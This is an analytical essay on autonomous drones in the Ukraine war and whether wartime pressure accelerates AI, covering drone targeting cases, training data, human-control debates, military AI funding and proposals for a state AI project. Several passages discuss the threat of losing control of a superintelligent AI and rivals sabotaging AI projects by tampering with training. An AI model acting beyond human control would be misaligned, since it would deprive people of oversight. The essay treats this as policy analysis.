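In the earliest reported case, ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026) that they flew in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video feed or other link, and would attack whatever they found in a given area. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

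UNITED24 Media points out that these statements are the only evidence. There was no video link, so nobody saw the attack, and in a heavily contested area another weapon might have caused some of the damage. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed, which seems right.

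The evidence about Russian drones is better because Ukraine has the wreckage. CSIS judged in April 2026 that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no parts for a link to an operator.

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian officers and the investigators who examined the debris, people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was supposed to find a target, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

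Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Each had cameras and a Jetson Orin computer but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The data on the drone's computer were not encrypted, so investigators could see the pictures of terrain it used to stay on course and the code listing the objects it should attack.

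The code that searches for propane tanks is the strongest evidence that the software selected the target. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. But the evidence comes from one side in the war, and Nvidia confirmed only that photographs of the debris showed its product. Those photographs were of two other drones that had failed to explode, not the one that killed the three people. Even so, several independent signs agree, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits them all.

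Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded, so the two statements may be consistent.

These attacks are still exceptional. Meduza reports that until then both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the end of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. In June Valle wrote that pilots still flew the drones to their targets by hand, and that full autonomy might be possible but armies would hardly want it. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. A few drones have probably selected their own targets, but people still choose them for nearly all the rest.

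### Combat footage as training data

A neural network trained only on clear pictures of tanks will be bad at recognising a tank under netting in the snow. Ukraine has an enormous amount of more realistic footage because almost every attack drone carries a camera. The Fourth Law trains its network on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, other vehicles and flying objects.

The government controls access to some of this material through Brave1 Dataroom, a secure system where developers can train and test their networks. ForUA reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by August 2026. The data come from ordinary and thermal cameras and cover various types of aerial target in different weather and at different times of day.

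Ukraine also shares data with foreign partners, the best known of which is Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for armies and governments. According to The Insider, Fedorov said after meeting Palantir's chief executive in May 2026 that partners could train their AI models on real data from a modern war, while Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu (2026) calls the collection unparalleled and recommends that Western allies use it.

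Russia has its own footage. CSIS reports that ZALA seems to have retrained the Lancet's networks on larger and better datasets, apparently including many types of Western equipment. Mushtra-E uses only data from its owner's drones, to keep sensitive images from reaching anyone else.

Footage from the front over-represents attacks in which jamming failed, because a radio drone that loses its video link stops sending pictures. Developers who train AI on this footage need to correct for that bias. Fibre-optic drones, which compete with AI as an answer to jamming, may help because they send a clear picture right up to impact. Their footage is probably also being used to train AI.

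The war has clearly sped up this part of the technology, because a peacetime army can photograph its own tanks and stage exercises but cannot film thousands of enemy vehicles whose crews are trying to hide from it.

### Other reasons to automate

Jamming has led to fibre-optic drones as well as AI. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming while keeping a pilot in full control, and they became the main answer to it in Ukraine's National Guard, at least. Software has the advantage where cable is too short, too heavy or too expensive. Long-range drones cannot use a cable, so it makes sense that Russia has put so much work into camera navigation for them.

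Ukraine's naval drones, by comparison, use satellite links such as Starlink, which have let operators on shore steer them throughout a mission. Kasapoğlu writes that Ukraine did not pursue full autonomy at sea, and that keeping people in control got the boats into combat sooner than developing and certifying an autonomous system would have. Where the link worked, Ukraine had much less need for autonomy, as the jamming argument predicts. But the example also shows that wartime urgency can favour human control if remote operation by camera is quicker to get working.

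A shortage of pilots is another reason to automate. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets, and Kasapoğlu notes that Ukraine cannot match Russia's numbers. Fedorov argues that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible because this saves soldiers' lives, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. He would presumably want this even without jamming.

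Jamming and a shortage of pilots should lead to different products. An army worried about jamming needs software for the part of the flight where the link fails. An army short of pilots needs one person to be able to launch many drones. Terminal guidance saves very little of a pilot's time:

0.5 km ÷ 10 km = 5 per cent of a 10-kilometre flight

The most widely used kind of autonomy may make a drone pilot's job easier to learn, but each drone still needs a pilot. It is therefore the kind that jamming explains best. Drones that select their own targets would help with jamming and reduce the need for pilots, so jamming alone cannot explain why both armies are testing them.

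Speed is another reason to automate interceptors. A pilot chasing a jet-powered Geran has very little time to correct a mistake, even with a perfect link. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last step.

Most of the underlying technology came from civilian products. Before the war Azhnyuk ran a company that sold a million cameras for watching pets and throwing them treats. Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin to students and start-ups. CSIS traces the Lancet's "Ira" to IRRA, software that ZALA also offers for inspecting energy equipment and spotting fires. Among 705 AI-related parts found in Russian drones, American companies made 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, mostly ordinary commercial products.

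Without the war, cameras that recognise objects would still exist, and some armies would probably be testing them on drones. The war gave engineers like Azhnyuk a reason to build weapons, as well as footage and customers. As with the FPV drone, the war sped up the technology's later development much more than the original idea.

CSIS cites heavy losses as well as jamming as reasons for Russia's move away from remote control, which seems fair. Jamming is the best explanation for terminal guidance and camera navigation, but a weaker one for drones that select their own targets.

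### The dispute over human control

Rights groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly oppose weapons that attack without a person involved. The law of war requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and critics doubt that software can do this reliably. Its errors also depend on where an army uses it. Suppose a drone's software correctly recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. On a road with 20 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would pick out:

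military trucks: 0.95 × 20 = 19

civilian vehicles: 0.02 × 500 = 10

About a third of the drone's targets would be civilian. The same software would make no such mistakes on a stretch of the front with no civilians, so test results from there are a poor guide to what the drone would do in a city.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no person approved the attack. An article in Small Wars Journal raises the question of whether the programmer, the commander who launched the drone or the government that allowed the test should answer for a death. In the Zaporizhzhia case responsibility is easier to assign, because people sent the drone to a petrol station and trained it to attack propane tanks. It would be harder if a commander sent a drone against military trucks and it hit an ambulance, because the commander would not have chosen the ambulance and the programmer might not have known where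 the drone would fly.

Some experts reply that AI could make weapons safer. An artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit, whereas a drone with a camera might recognise a bus and turn away. This is a good argument for adding such a check to weapons that otherwise have none, but it doesn't justify removing a pilot who can already see the target.

Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a person makes the final decision. UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, though the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Fedorov said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths have been reported from these tests, but a test over enemy-held territory is hard to distinguish from an attack.

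Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is a "nonsensical argument", because operators are pressured to accept whatever the machine suggests. His point applies more to a person approving a list of suggested targets than to a pilot who finds a vehicle, watches it and then switches on the lock. With terminal guidance, that pilot still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack if the link is lost in the last few seconds.

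Hoskins also expects a country whose existence is at stake to use whatever it has, regardless of the law. Fedorov went further, according to razomua.media, and called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", which he said will protect the countries that possess them. His strategy caused disagreement within the Ukrainian command. 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone forces, has warned about losing control over military AI.

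States are still negotiating at the United Nations, and no binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A country under attack can reasonably use terminal guidance without waiting for a treaty. The case for not waiting is weaker for drones that select their own targets, because cables and terminal guidance already let pilots attack through much of the jamming. That case would be stronger if Ukraine ran short of pilots, or if Russian drones became too fast for people to intercept.

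## Whether AI as a whole follows the wartime pattern

Software that recognises trucks from a drone is a very small part of AI. Frontier models run in data centres on thousands of specialised chips, so the war in Ukraine could be speeding up drone software without affecting them.

### Three patterns to look for

The V-1, the atomic bomb and the proximity fuze each suggest something different to look for in the record of AI.

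| Weapon | How it came into use | What the same pattern would look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| V-1 | A new military need revived a rejected design | Armed forces pay to revive methods that researchers had dropped |
| Atomic bomb | A government paid for several routes at once and built the factories | A state programme has the best models and sets the pace |
| Proximity fuze | Engineers fitted radio, which already worked, into a shell | Armed forces adapt models that companies built for other customers |

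The methods behind today's AI have a history a little like the V-1's. Most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks by the early 2000s. Interest returned after 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

Neural networks, like the V-1, were shelved and later revived, but their revival did not require a war. The Luftwaffe took up the V-1 while it was still inaccurate, whereas neural networks came back because they had started to work. Chips had become fast enough, and researchers had collected over a million labelled pictures from the web.

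### Who pays for frontier AI

The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, but companies pay for frontier AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that several corporate-funded "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt owns the company behind the Bumblebee drone, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that prepares training data. They add that investment in training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade, so the growth began years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

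Borrowing gives some idea of the current scale of AI investment. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Some of that money may not go to AI, but the figure also excludes what the companies invest from their profits.

Military spending on AI is harder to isolate, because defence budgets seldom separate the software from the machines that run it. The nearest American equivalent is the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office for drones and other unmanned systems. DAWG received $225.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The request is 242 times the 2026 budget, a far steeper rise than the OSRD's in the Second World War.

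The request makes the change look bigger than it is. Only $1 billion was in the base budget, and the Pentagon hoped to get most of the rest through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still seeking $50 billion that way, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. The money would also pay for much more than AI. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that it covers procurement, maintenance and training for all unmanned systems.

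The Manhattan Project offers another comparison. Hendrycks and his co-authors say it took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which fits its busiest year. GDP is now about $33 trillion, judging by the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which puts a defence budget of $1.07 trillion at 3.22 per cent of it. The same share today would be:

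0.004 × $33 trillion = $132 billion a year

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $0.2 billion | Received |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, base budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, total | $54.6 billion | Requested |
| The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, today | $132 billion a year | Calculated |
| Bonds from the largest cloud companies, 2026 | Over $300 billion | Forecast for the year |

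The cloud companies' borrowing alone is more than twice what the Manhattan Project would cost today at its peak, and over five times the whole DAWG request. The Pentagon also buys AI through other offices, some of them secret, so DAWG's budget understates the Pentagon's AI spending. Companies would still pay for most of the work even if Congress approved the full request.

### The pace without a war programme

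Companies also lead in what their models can do. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks, and that models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

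The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times

The tasks are largely software work with clear instructions, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for three days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also finds that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis.

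Experts on Ukraine put the drone adaptation cycle at between two weeks and six months. Drone improvements, such as a new antenna, can't be measured in hours of software work, but frontier AI models are clearly improving on a similar timescale without an enemy forcing their makers to hurry.

Much of the recent speed comes from AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, who calculate that this help multiplies the company's pace by 1.7. Everything else would then account for:

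2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 1.2

Extra money and staff and stronger competition would together have added about a fifth to the pace, and military demand could account for only part of that. The estimate is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The calculation also takes the original pace as given, though rivalry with China may have helped attract the investment behind it.

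METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy orders in the Second World War hid inventions from enemy countries, whereas Anthropic hid its methods from competitors.

A secret government programme could be ahead of the companies, as the Manhattan Project was ahead of any public work, but it would be hard to hide. A sudden silence from leading AI researchers would be at least as noticeable as the one that alerted Georgii Flerov to the American bomb project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite images easily reveal undeclared data centres.

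AI resembles the bomb programme in that several organisations are working towards the same goal in parallel. But no government planned this parallel effort, and the companies mostly build the same broad type of neural network, so a single obstacle could delay them all, much as one shared condition could have stopped every route to the bomb.

### Fitting commercial models to military work

The proximity fuze is a better match for AI. Armed forces are adapting general-purpose models much as drone makers adapted civilian chips. These models are too large to run on a small drone, so they are more useful to intelligence analysts and planners, who have a reliable connection and more than a few seconds to decide.

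The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as it had just before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems, so a mistranslation could contribute to a wrong target even if the model didn't select targets itself.

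The war sped up the models' adoption, and a 200-fold increase in about five months is very fast. But there is little reason to think the war sped up their development, since the models already existed and their makers had developed them mainly for other customers.

Commercial models come with terms of use that can restrict military applications, a problem the fuze's designers never had. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

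On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. She called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, Anthropic's model, and choose another supplier.

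A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed and upheld the label on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the company was considering its options. The label stood after the ruling, but the court does not hear appeals from California, so its decision did not simply overturn Lin's.

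The OSRD compromised in its dispute over patents because it needed the companies. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, so it had less reason to compromise. Anthropic also had many civilian customers, so it could refuse military work more easily than a manufacturer in a country at total war could.

The comparison with the fuze is weak in one respect. Merle Tuve's team had to improve the radio technology itself before it would work in a shell, whereas the dispute with Anthropic was about permission to use a model, and winning it would not have improved the model.

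### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with top priority for the supplies they need. This plan sounds more like the OSRD's contracts than like Los Alamos.

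President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission compared the programme's urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. The order required the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, using the data and supercomputers of its national laboratories, but did not create a state project to build AGI.

There are reasonable arguments for a state project. A government could direct chips and electricity to one place, much as Leslie Groves got silver from the Treasury. It could also pause for safety tests without losing customers to a competitor. Security might also be better, though Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside an army-run laboratory.

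The need for funding is a much weaker argument for a government takeover of AI development than it was for the Manhattan Project in 1942, when no company would have paid for the plants itself. AI companies are already raising more than a new Manhattan Project would cost. A government that took over their researchers and chips might gain very little time, and could lose some by reorganising them.

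Hendrycks and colleagues think a US government project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would be dangerous. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government has requisitioned. Its stated aim would be to use superintelligence to gain a lasting American monopoly on power. Satellites could easily find the compound, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

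Their main objection is that China would not wait for the project to finish. Success would leave China at the mercy of the United States, and an AI that the Americans lost control of would threaten China too. Either prospect would give China a reason to interfere, first by spying, then by tampering with the model's training, launching cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, firing missiles. Spies and hackers could still get into an underground data centre, which would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

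The essay calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Each country holds back because it expects its rival to disable any AI project that looks too threatening. On this view, a government project set up to win the race could delay superintelligence.

The history of the bomb gives this prediction mixed support. Allied bombers disrupted German atomic research during the war. But the United States let the Soviet Union develop a bomb in peacetime, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did. Cyber sabotage is cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid, so rivals may be less restrained with AI.

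The objection also applies to company projects. If China would sabotage a government data centre because of what its AI might soon do, it would have the same reason to sabotage a company's. A government project would be more provocative mainly because of its declared aim. The objection is therefore a better argument against racing to superintelligence than for leaving the race to companies.

As part of their alternative, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more AI chips and drones domestically. Schmidt has a business interest in drones.

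### Rivalry and caution

Soviet-American rivalry produced the hydrogen bomb about as quickly as World War II had produced the atomic bomb, so rivalry without war could speed up AI in the same way. It is hard to tell how much rivalry with China speeds up American AI, because American companies also compete with each other and would do so even if China had no AI industry.

Rivalry may matter more as a reason not to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a group that opposes any government requirements on AI companies, even tests for dangerous capabilities, because these might let China win. President Trump also opposed curbs on AI at a White House summit on 24 September 2026, while Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

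Rivals may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might tolerate a chance of more than 10 per cent of losing control of an AI if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, in which some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton said he would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and calculations put the risk lower than that.

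The essay places this conversation after Germany's defeat, when there was less reason to hurry. Compton's memoirs place it in the summer of 1942, when the fear of a German bomb was at its height. If he remembered correctly, he set a very strict limit despite the intense rivalry. But Groves readily skipped pilot plants and ordered reactors before anyone had run one. The pressure to hurry seems to have weakened ordinary engineering caution more than caution about a catastrophe.

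That is only partly reassuring about AI, because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI the way physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. An official worried about China could easily settle on a conveniently low estimate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). He said this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition.

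Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how it would work, and the United States was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies.

A drone selecting a truck to attack is probably not a "major" military action, so the agreement may not affect the weapons in Ukraine that come closest to autonomy. The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI and sets no limit on how quickly either country develops it. Still, Britain and Germany could not have held such talks in 1944. Rivals who are not at war can negotiate, which gives them more room for caution.

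### What Ukraine cannot test

Ukraine is only one war, and heavy jamming there makes onboard software unusually valuable. The Israeli military sharply increased its use of commercial AI to process intelligence. A war at sea or between countries with more satellites might create demand for other kinds of AI.

The war in Ukraine also mainly shows how wartime pressure affects small AI models. Training on footage of camouflaged tanks would do little to improve a model that writes software, so even a large improvement in drone AI might never lead to better frontier models.

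A wider effect might show up as faster progress in frontier AI after the full-scale war began in February 2022. METR found that an exponential trend, with a constant doubling time, fitted its measurements of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. It also fitted better than a hyperbolic curve, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. This gives no sign of a lasting change in 2022, but METR was not looking for one, and its test could have missed a small change. A larger change would have been hard to attribute to the war, because OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion and set off a rush of investment.

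The United States offers at least a partial comparison for military adoption. It had leading AI companies, an enormous defence budget and Ukraine's experience to learn from, but it was not fighting Russia. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones as a counter to China. By 2025 Replicator was struggling, with no permanent home or steady funding, and the Pentagon folded it into DAWG late that year, according to Defense One (2026). In its statement on the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained that the armed forces were slow to buy new technology and apply lessons from modern battlefields.

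This suggests that being in the war speeds up adoption, and that money and technology alone are not enough. The comparison is weak, though, because the United States wanted drones for the Pacific, where distances are much greater, and because American officials were also watching Ukraine. When the Pentagon presented its 2027 budget request, its acting budget chief, Jules Hurst, said that drone warfare was rapidly changing the battlefield (DefenseScoop, 2026). The war may therefore be speeding up drone programmes in countries that are not fighting, in which case those programmes are a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

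Any wider effect may also take longer than four years to appear. Gross and Sampat found that the places with the most OSRD funding were still increasing their lead in patents in 1970. If Ukrainian drone engineers go on to start civilian robotics or AI companies, much of the war's effect on AI will come in the 2030s or later.
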